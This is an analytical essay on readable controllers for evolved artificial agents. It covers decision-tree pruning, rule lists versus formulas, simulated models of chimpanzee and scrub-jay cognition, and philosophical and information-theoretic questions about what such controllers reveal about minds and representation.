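*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* starts with trees of up to 1,024 leaves, fitted to neural networks, and compares three methods of removing branches step by step. The first limits the tree's depth. The second removes questions where nearly all cases already lead to the same action. The third removes the least-visited nodes, runs the tree again, and restores those nodes if the reward has dropped too far. The third method did best in most tasks.

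Reward generally declined as trees shrank, and in most tasks it fell sharply beyond a certain point. But a pole-balancing tree went from eight leaves to six without doing worse, and pruning sometimes improved the reward in the Acrobot task. In a version of the landing task, the full tree with 1,024 leaves scored 236.5, one with 126 leaves scored 163.5, and one with 32 leaves scored 206.4. The 32-leaf tree's lead over the 126-leaf tree may be partly luck, because scores varied widely between attempts, with standard deviations of 91 to 150.

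On two locomotion tasks, even the unpruned trees earned only about half the reward of the networks they came from, so some controllers may have no faithful tree that a person could read. The study measures readability by the number of leaves and did not test it on people. Its 32 leaves are still far more than the seven or so things that Rudin says people can handle.

Pruning an evolved agent's least-visited branches first could remove the breeding branch early, because the agent seldom uses it. If the agents evolved without a score, researchers would have to count surviving offspring instead of checking the reward.

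### Tree, rule list or formula

Wang and colleagues argue that even a tree with five splits is harder to understand than a short formula, because the reader has to trace each path. Their only support is the example agent whose formula compares three grass readings with age. They show no tree for the same agent and report no test with readers. The example also favours formulas, since fitted trees handle comparisons between percepts badly.

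Some human evidence on formulas comes from Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*. In their online survey, 334 people each answered eight multiple-choice questions about what a formula would output or how it would behave. The researchers combined correctness and confidence into a percentage score, and fitted this equation to it:

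score = 79.1 − 0.2*ℓ* − 0.5*n* − 3.4*m* − 4.5*c*

Here *ℓ* is the number of variables, constants and operations, *n* is the number of operations, *m* is the number of non-arithmetic operations such as sines, and *c* counts how often one of these comes directly inside another. Adding a variable to a sum lowers the predicted score by 0.9 points, but wrapping a cosine in a sine lowers it by 8.6. A short formula can therefore be harder to understand than a much longer one.

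The survey did not include trees or "argmax", the operation in Wang and colleagues' formula, so it cannot settle the dispute. Slack and colleagues' participants did better with trees than with logistic regression, which is a kind of formula, but the regression required much more arithmetic than picking the largest of four numbers.

An invented policy allows a direct comparison. The agent senses its energy and whether food is within reach, and it can reproduce, eat or move. Here is the policy as a tree:

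```
Is food within reach?
├─ yes: is energy above 20?
│  ├─ yes: reproduce
│  └─ no: eat
└─ no: is energy above 15?
   ├─ yes: reproduce
   └─ no: move
```

As a rule list, it reads:

1. If energy is above 20, reproduce.
2. If food is within reach, eat.
3. If energy is above 15, reproduce.
4. Otherwise, move.

And as a formula:

action = argmax(energy, 20 × food, 15)

"Food" is 1 if there is food within reach and 0 if there isn't. The three positions stand for reproduce, eat and move, and in a tie the later position wins. All three versions choose the same action in every situation. To find out when the agent breeds, a reader has to do the following:

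| Form | Steps | Checks | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Find both "reproduce" leaves and read the two answers that lead to each | 4 | Stopping at the first leaf |
| Rule list | Read rule 1, then read rule 3 together with the requirement that rules 1 and 2 did not apply | 4 | Reading rule 3 alone and concluding that the agent always breeds above 15 |
| Formula | Compare energy with the other two entries, once with food at 1 and once with food at 0 | 4 | Assuming that breeding has priority because it comes first |

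The agent breeds when it has more than 20 units of energy if food is within reach, and more than 15 if it isn't. The formula is by far the shortest version of this rule, but it takes as many checks as the others, and the reader has to work out the threshold for each case, which the tree shows directly.

This policy is probably easiest to read as a tree, and Wang and colleagues' example agent as a formula. To test their claim fairly, researchers would give people several evolved controllers in each form and ask what an agent does in a given situation and in which situations it breeds.

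## What a readable controller says about cognition

A person who can follow every rule of an evolved controller knows exactly how the agent chooses its actions, but needs a further argument to draw a conclusion about minds. The best such argument comes from the study of animals, where researchers can observe behaviour but not the rules behind it.

### The case for simulated agents

In *Agent-based Models for Animal Cognition* (2008), van der Vaart and Verbrugge start from an experiment by Hare and others in which two chimpanzees compete for two pieces of food. The subordinate can see both, but a barrier hides one from the dominant. The subordinate generally heads for the hidden piece. Hare's team concluded that chimpanzees can reason about what others see, which would be part of a "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states to others. But the chimpanzee would make the same choice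 if it simply had an innate preference for eating behind barriers, or if it had learned that it keeps more food that way without understanding why.

In a simulation, the researcher controls the agents' evolutionary history, has a complete record of what they have learned, and can inspect their internal workings. Van der Vaart and Verbrugge propose evolving agents with if-then rules, because neural networks are too hard to read. Agents in one population might have to hide food from each other, while those in a second might have to cooperate to get it. Comparing the rules that evolved would help test two rival explanations of why theory of mind arose. Hahm (2025), in *Experiments in Advancing the Evolution of Artificial Animals*, makes a similar case for artificial animals, which are simple enough to dissect and can take the same psychological tests as real animals.

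The 2008 prototype applies the technique to an easier problem. Its agents, called Grazers, look for food and avoid predators. In each cycle a Grazer follows the first rule that applies, which makes it move, turn, search at random or hide where predators cannot see it. Selection is by score, with each Grazer leaving offspring in proportion to the food it has collected. Over a 50-round run, the Grazers' average lifespan rose from 136 to 182 cycles.

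The obvious solution has three rules: hide if a predator is in view, go to food if it is in view, and search if it isn't. A sizeable share of Grazers evolved exactly these rules in only 3 of the 20 runs. In two other runs, the main protection against predators was the rule "if no food is in view, hide". This rule doesn't test for predators, so these Grazers would freeze even in a world without any. Someone who saw one freeze as a predator passed would naturally say that it was hiding from the predator, and might learn otherwise only by reading the rule.

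Most Grazers in those two runs had this list:

1. If food is in view, move to it.
2. If no food is in view, hide.
3. If no predator is in view, search.

The first two rules cover every possible situation, so in this order the third can never fire, although Van der Vaart and Verbrugge write that it makes these Grazers search for food. The Grazers instead stay hidden until food appears. This is less risky than it sounds because a Grazer sees about 1 per cent of its world, which always contains 200 food items. If the items are spread evenly, it has about two in view on average.

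The prototype could not have produced a theory of mind, because its rules link what a Grazer sees directly to what it does. A rule such as "if another agent is facing you, it sees you" produces a fact about the other agent instead of an action, and the prototype cannot represent such facts. Its rules could have tested whether a predator was facing the Grazer, but conditions of this type never spread. They could arise only by mutation, and an unsuitable condition was likely to ruin the only rule that led the Grazer to food.

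Van der Vaart and Verbrugge conclude that a fixed sequence of rules cannot capture complex reasoning. They want future agents to choose between rules flexibly and to chain several together. That would make the agents more interesting to psychologists but harder to read.

### A rival to theory of mind

The same researchers later built a model by hand to study real animals. Western scrub-jays bury food to eat later. If another bird was watching, they often dig the food up once they are alone and bury it somewhere else, which is called re-caching. One explanation is that the jay knows the other bird saw the hiding place and may steal the food. Another is that jays have learned several separate rules from experience.

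Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'*, offer a third explanation, based on stress and faulty memory. Their "virtual bird" has one rule that they assume it learned earlier, which is to bury food far from onlookers. Its re-caching comes about in four steps:

1. An onlooker causes stress, which makes the bird dig up and rebury worms during the first session.
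2. Later, the bird remembers burying worms in many places that are now empty.
3. It looks there and finds nothing, which causes more stress.
4. The stress makes it re-cache the worms it does find.

In the second session the virtual bird has no memory of being watched, but it still matched the real birds in simulations of two published experiments. It re-cached more if another bird had watched it, especially if that bird was dominant, and it re-cached a larger proportion from the tray nearer the onlooker. Van der Vaart and colleagues tuned three parameters to fit the real birds' behaviour, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, though they report that the exact values made little difference.

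The model shows that stress and memory errors are enough to produce these results, so theory of mind is not necessary for them. It does not show which mechanism real jays use, as van der Vaart and colleagues acknowledge. More than one mechanism can be enough. In *Corvid Re-Caching with Theory of Mind*, Van Dalen (2015) gave virtual birds theory of mind, which the earlier model had left out, and they also behaved like the real ones.

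To choose between such models, researchers need a situation in which the models predict different behaviour. One of the four predictions listed by van der Vaart and colleagues is that any cause of stress should increase re-caching. Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested this with eight jays. They secretly removed all the peanuts that each bird had buried in a tray, then returned the tray with a new one and 40 more peanuts. For comparison, each bird also got back a tray that it had only ever had with nothing to bury. The birds buried about the same number of peanuts in both cases (p = 0.73), but they put a smaller proportion in the emptied tray, so they had apparently noticed the loss.

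In another experiment, the jays buried some peanuts while being watched and others in private, all in the same tray. They later re-cached a higher proportion of the peanuts they had buried while being watched. The stress model doesn't easily explain this, because a failed search should affect all nearby peanuts alike.

Eight birds is a small sample. The theft experiment also measured how many new peanuts the birds buried, not how many old ones they moved, so it tests the model only because the model attributes burying and reburying to the same drive. Even so, the two experiments together are good evidence against stress as the main cause in real jays. They do not establish theory of mind, since a jay that followed the rule "move whatever you buried while watched" would also pass.

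The debate has continued. *After 150 years of watching* (2022) points out that the theory-of-mind account and the learned-rule account both rely on the same general experience of the birds. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) still interprets re-caching as a sign of theory of mind. Models that must fit many experiments at once may help, because a mechanism tuned to one experiment can fail on another. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (2023) takes this approach to memory and planning, and formalises the procedures of 28 published experiments.

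An evolved rule list has an advantage over the virtual bird because it is the mechanism the agent actually uses, so it is the true explanation of the agent's behavior as well as a sufficient one. But if someone presents the agent as a model of an animal, the rules may be enough to explain the animal's behavior without being the mechanism the animal uses.

### Morgan's canon

In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Under this principle, known as Morgan's canon, a simple model that can explain the action would be a reason to reject a more complex explanation. But we would still need a reason to think that the simpler mechanism is more likely to be the real one. Morgan later added that the canon does not exclude a higher explanation if there is independent evidence that the animal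 has the higher faculty.

It is also unclear what counts as a simpler explanation. The learned-rule account of re-caching requires only modest abilities but needs a separate rule for almost every experiment, whereas theory of mind would explain many results with a single, demanding ability. The stress model was meant to explain many results while requiring only modest abilities. Thom and Clayton object that the model loses much of its simplicity if burying and reburying turn out to have different causes.

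Evolutionary history can favour explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process. The primatologist Frans de Waal argued that if two closely related species behave alike, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes are responsible, because otherwise evolution must have produced the same behaviour in two different ways. This argument is reasonable for chimpanzees and humans but much weaker for jays, whose last common ancestor with humans lived over 300 million years ago.

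Evolved agents provide some evidence about when simple mechanisms are likely. In *Computational evolution of decision-making strategies*, Kvam, Cesario and colleagues (2015) evolved small networks of logic gates to decide which of two sources was sending them noisy signals. The score counted only correct answers, with no penalty for complexity. In the easiest worlds, the networks ended up with about 15 to 20 connections and relied mainly on the latest signals. In the hardest worlds, they had about 35 and used a longer history. The result suggests that a preference for simple explanations of an animal's behavior should depend on how hard a problem its ancestors faced, although the number of connections does not measure how high a mental faculty is.

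Readers of an evolved rule list don't need Morgan's canon, because they can see from the list whether the agent uses a simple rule or a complex one.

### What a rule list cannot show

The designer decides what the rules can be about. In *Combining Evolution and Learning in Computational Ecosystems*, Strannegård, Xu and colleagues (2020) gave their artificial animals needs such as energy and water, and built them so that every decision aims to keep those needs satisfied. Someone who inspected such an animal and found that it seeks energy would only be learning what its designers chose. Strannegård and colleagues do not claim that their model is biologically realistic. The name of the Grazers' "hide" action could similarly mislead a reader into thinking that the Grazer knows about observers, when the action only makes it stop and become invisible.

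The designer also decides whether the agent can have a memory. If no rule can change anything that a later rule tests, the agent always responds to the same percepts in the same way, whatever happened to it before. We can't tell from such an agent's lack of memory whether memory would have been useful. Baptista's ant-world agent had a memory only because its pheromone flag happened to work as one.

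Behaviour can also seem to require memory when it does not. In *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity* (2005), agents had to categorise objects even though identical sensor readings could call for different actions. Agents with memory used it to deal with this ambiguity, but agents without memory could also cope. An agent's movements affect what it senses next, so an agent without memory may be able to move until its readings are unambiguous.

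### Simon's ant and Braitenberg's vehicles

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon wrote about an ant walking home across a beach. Its path is full of detours and would be hard to describe. Simon explained that the ant keeps heading roughly for home and goes around whatever is in its way, so most of the path's complexity comes from the beach.

The same is true of Baptista's agent. Once its flag is on, it only goes forward or turns left, depending on where it sees food. In a patch of scattered food, this produces an irregular path from one item to the next, but on empty ground the agent just turns on the spot. The order in which it visits the food depends on where the food is, though someone who saw only the path through the patch might think the agent had planned that order.

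In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg showed that very little wiring can produce behaviour that looks emotional. One of his imaginary vehicles has two light sensors at the front and two wheels at the back, each with its own motor. More light on a sensor makes the connected wheel turn faster. The table shows what happens when a light is ahead and to the left.

| Wiring | What the vehicle does | How it looks |
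|---|---|---|
| Each sensor drives the wheel on its own side | The left wheel turns faster, so the vehicle turns right, away from the light | Fear |
| Each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side | The right wheel turns faster, so the vehicle turns towards the light and speeds up | Aggression |

Braitenberg argued more broadly that it is easier to work out a vehicle's behaviour from its wiring than to guess its wiring from its behaviour. This supports van der Vaart and Verbrugge's case for looking inside agents, but it also counts against expecting the inside to look as rich as the behaviour. A readable controller is often most useful for showing that an agent does something impressive with a very simple mechanism.

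### Dennett's reply and Block's

An agent with simple rules may still have beliefs and desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. We can use the laws of physics, use our knowledge of how the system is designed to work, or treat it as a rational agent and ask what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett called the third way the intentional stance. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if this stance reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour. Finding a simple mechanism behind that behaviour does not show that the system lacks them, since human brains also consist of parts that believe nothing.

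We can apply Dennett's test to Baptista's agent by assuming that it wants food and offspring. We then correctly predict that it will approach food ahead of it, eat what it can reach, and breed when it has energy to spare. But if we move the food patch 300 units away after the agent has turned its flag on, it should stay where it is until it starves, whereas an agent that wanted food would soon look elsewhere. The intentional stance works in ordinary conditions, and the rule list lets us identify in advance situations where it fails.

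Dennett could accept this, because he thought that beliefs come in degrees and that even a thermostat is a minimal case. The agent would then count as having beliefs and desires in a very minimal sense. This is a weaker claim than saying that the agent has the goal of producing offspring, using "goal" in the sense distinguished earlier from a priority and an adaptation.

Ned Block argued in 1981 that a system can behave intelligently without being intelligent. He imagined a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could pass for an intelligent person, but Block argued that it has no intelligence of its own and only plays back that of its programmers. The machine would have to store far too many conversations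 to be built, but Block thought this did not matter, because his argument depends only on the possibility of two systems that behave identically when one is intelligent and the other isn't.

With a rule list, the two systems are small enough to write down. Only 256 combinations of percepts matter in practice to Baptista's sixteen rules, counting the flag, which is the list's one bit of memory, so a table with 256 rows could produce the same behaviour. Without the flag, the table would need a row for every possible history, as Block's machine does. Each pass has 128 combinations if we ignore the flag, so ten passes would require 128<sup>10</sup> rows, or about 10<sup>21</sup>.

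We can learn whether the agent uses the sixteen rules, the small table or the enormous one by reading its controller, but not by observing its behaviour. If Block is right that internal processes matter, readable controllers provide the evidence that behaviour cannot. But we can't learn from them which internal processes a mind requires, which is what philosophers disagree about.

### Command neurons in evolved networks

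Some of the best evidence of memory in evolved agents comes from those with neural networks, even though such controllers are harder to read. *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents* (Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin, 1999) describes agents evolved on a walled grid with poison scattered everywhere and food in one corner. An agent could sense its own cell and three cells ahead, but could tell food from poison only when standing on it. It lived for 150 steps, and its score was the food it had eaten minus the poison.

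Successful agents switched between two behaviours. When exploring, they walked in straight lines and ignored anything to the side. When grazing, they turned to examine nearby items and stayed in a small area. A single "command neuron" controlled the switch. When the researchers forced it to stay active, the agent explored wherever it was, and when they forced it to stay silent, the agent grazed. Forcing the neuron's state, like ablating it, shows what its activity causes.

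In some experiments the agents received their coordinates, and in others they did not. In both cases the command neuron was mostly silent in the food zone and active elsewhere. A map of its activity looked like that of a place cell, a type of brain cell that is active in particular locations. But when the researchers moved the food, the two kinds of agent behaved very differently:

| | Agents that sense their coordinates | Agents that don't |
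|---|---|---|
| What silences the neuron | Being in the original food zone | Eating |
| When the food moves | They graze in the old place and score almost nothing | They graze in the new place |
| When there are two food zones | They graze only in the original corner | They graze in both |

The agents without coordinates relied on a short-term memory of recent meals, which could be mistaken for a map of the world. Eating silenced the neuron for an average of 4.7 steps, and the agent kept grazing as long as it kept finding food.

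Baptista's flag has a similar function, but it stays on permanently, whereas the command neuron's memory fades within a few steps. That is why the neural agent can leave an exhausted food zone and Baptista's agent can't.

A single switch like this may not be typical. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues also evolved agents that had to find food in the middle of the grid. These agents seemed to switch between kinds of behaviour too, but no single neuron was responsible.

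### Memory outside the controller

Randall Beer has evolved and analysed agents for what he calls minimally cognitive behaviour, the simplest behaviour that raises questions of interest to cognitive science. He summarised this work, which covers tasks such as telling objects apart and remembering something briefly, in *Evolution and Analysis of Minimally Cognitive Model Agents* (2002). He describes an agent's network as a dynamical system, in which many quantities change continuously and affect one another, instead of looking for a separate part that stores each fact. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark praises Beer's analysis of one such agent and notes that its behaviour seems, on the surface, well suited to a more traditional explanation that breaks the problem into parts.

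Beer argues in *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems* that the brain, body and environment should be analysed together. An abstract from the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences for his talk on the subject gives an example from joint work with Paul Williams. An agent sees two objects fall one after the other and must catch the second only if it is smaller than the first. Some agents evolved a largely "disembodied" strategy, while others evolved a strongly "embodied" one. For instance, a disembodied agent might store the first object's size in its network, while an embodied agent might record the size by moving to a position that depends on it. Someone who read only the embodied agent's controller could miss its memory.

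These agents may be useful whether or not they have minds. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, argue that simple systems can be valuable even if they are not cognitive, because they can correct mistaken ideas about what a behaviour requires. If a simple system does something that researchers thought required an internal representation, they have to revise that assumption. Correcting such assumptions is also the most defensible use of an evolved rule list in psychology.

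### A measure of representation

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, propose a way to measure how much an agent represents. They define representation as information about the environment that is in the agent's internal states but not in its current sensor readings. A camera that stores exactly what its sensor receives would therefore represent nothing. Their measure can be written as

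*R* = *H*(*E* | *S*) − *H*(*E* | *S*, *M*)

where *E* is the state of the environment, *S* the sensor readings and *M* the internal states. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is how uncertain we are about the environment if we know only what the agent senses, and the second is how uncertain we still are if we also know its internal states.

Marstaller and colleagues tested the measure, *R*, on agents that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The blocks moved diagonally, and the agents' four sensors had a gap in the middle, so most readings were ambiguous. They say this version of the task requires memory. They evolved ordinary neural networks and "Markov brains", which are networks of logic gates, 200 times each. Average *R* rose over 10,000 generations in both. At the end, Markov brains with higher *R* also tended to score better (a correlation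 of 0.55), but *R* and score were not significantly related in neural networks. The best neural network made 77 of 80 decisions correctly, while 18 of the Markov brains made no mistakes.

The researchers reduced one of these perfect Markov brains to eight logical formulas that use only "and", "or" and "not". They still call the result "epistemically opaque", meaning that we can write down the rules without understanding how they solve the task. *R* can help by showing which parts of the controller carry information about features such as a block's size or direction. But the researchers had to choose those features themselves, and they acknowledge that the choice reflects what they thought was important.

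### Applying the measure to the pheromone flag

The measure can also be applied to a rule list with a memory bit. For a list without memory, *M* never changes, so *R* is 0. For Baptista's agent, let *M* be the pheromone flag and let *E* be whether the agent is within 100 units of the food patch. Suppose that we record 100 passes on which the agent sees no food, with these invented results:

| | Near the patch | Far from the patch |
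|---|---|---|
| Flag off | 5 | 45 |
| Flag on | 50 | 0 |

The zero follows from the rules because the agent turns the flag on only when it sees food and afterwards moves forward only towards places where it can see more. When no food is in view, our uncertainty about whether the agent is near the patch is 0.99 bits without the flag and 0.23 bits with it, so the flag provides 0.76 bits. When food is in view, the agent must be near the patch, so the flag adds nothing. If the agent sees food on half of all passes, *R* is half of 0.76, or 0.38 bits.

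This result depends on counting the flag as an internal state. Baptista lists it among the agent's percepts, and if we include it in *S*, *R* falls to 0. Counting it as an internal state seems better, because the flag records something the agent did earlier. Marstaller and colleagues also count motor outputs as internal states, and their Markov brains can use these outputs as memory.

Energy is also a percept, but almost every exact energy value occurs only once in a recording. Knowing the value would therefore appear to remove all uncertainty about where the agent is, and the estimate of *R* would be 0. We would have to group the values, and the result would still depend on the groups, since an agent with more than 10 units must have eaten and so is probably near the patch.

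A positive *R* also doesn't show why the flag and the agent's location are correlated. The flag records that the agent has seen food, but it also keeps the agent near the patch. We could separate these two effects by moving an agent to empty ground while its flag is on. The flag would stay on and would then be wrong about the agent's location. Marstaller and colleagues treat the possibility of being wrong as part of what distinguishes a representation from a sensor reading, so by their definition the flag can count as a very simple representation, though the agent has no way to correct it.

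Finally, *R* does not show whether the agent uses the information. Suppose we gave the agent a second flag that always switched on together with the first, but no rule tested it. Both flags would have the same *R*, and only the rule list would show that the second does not affect what the agent does.
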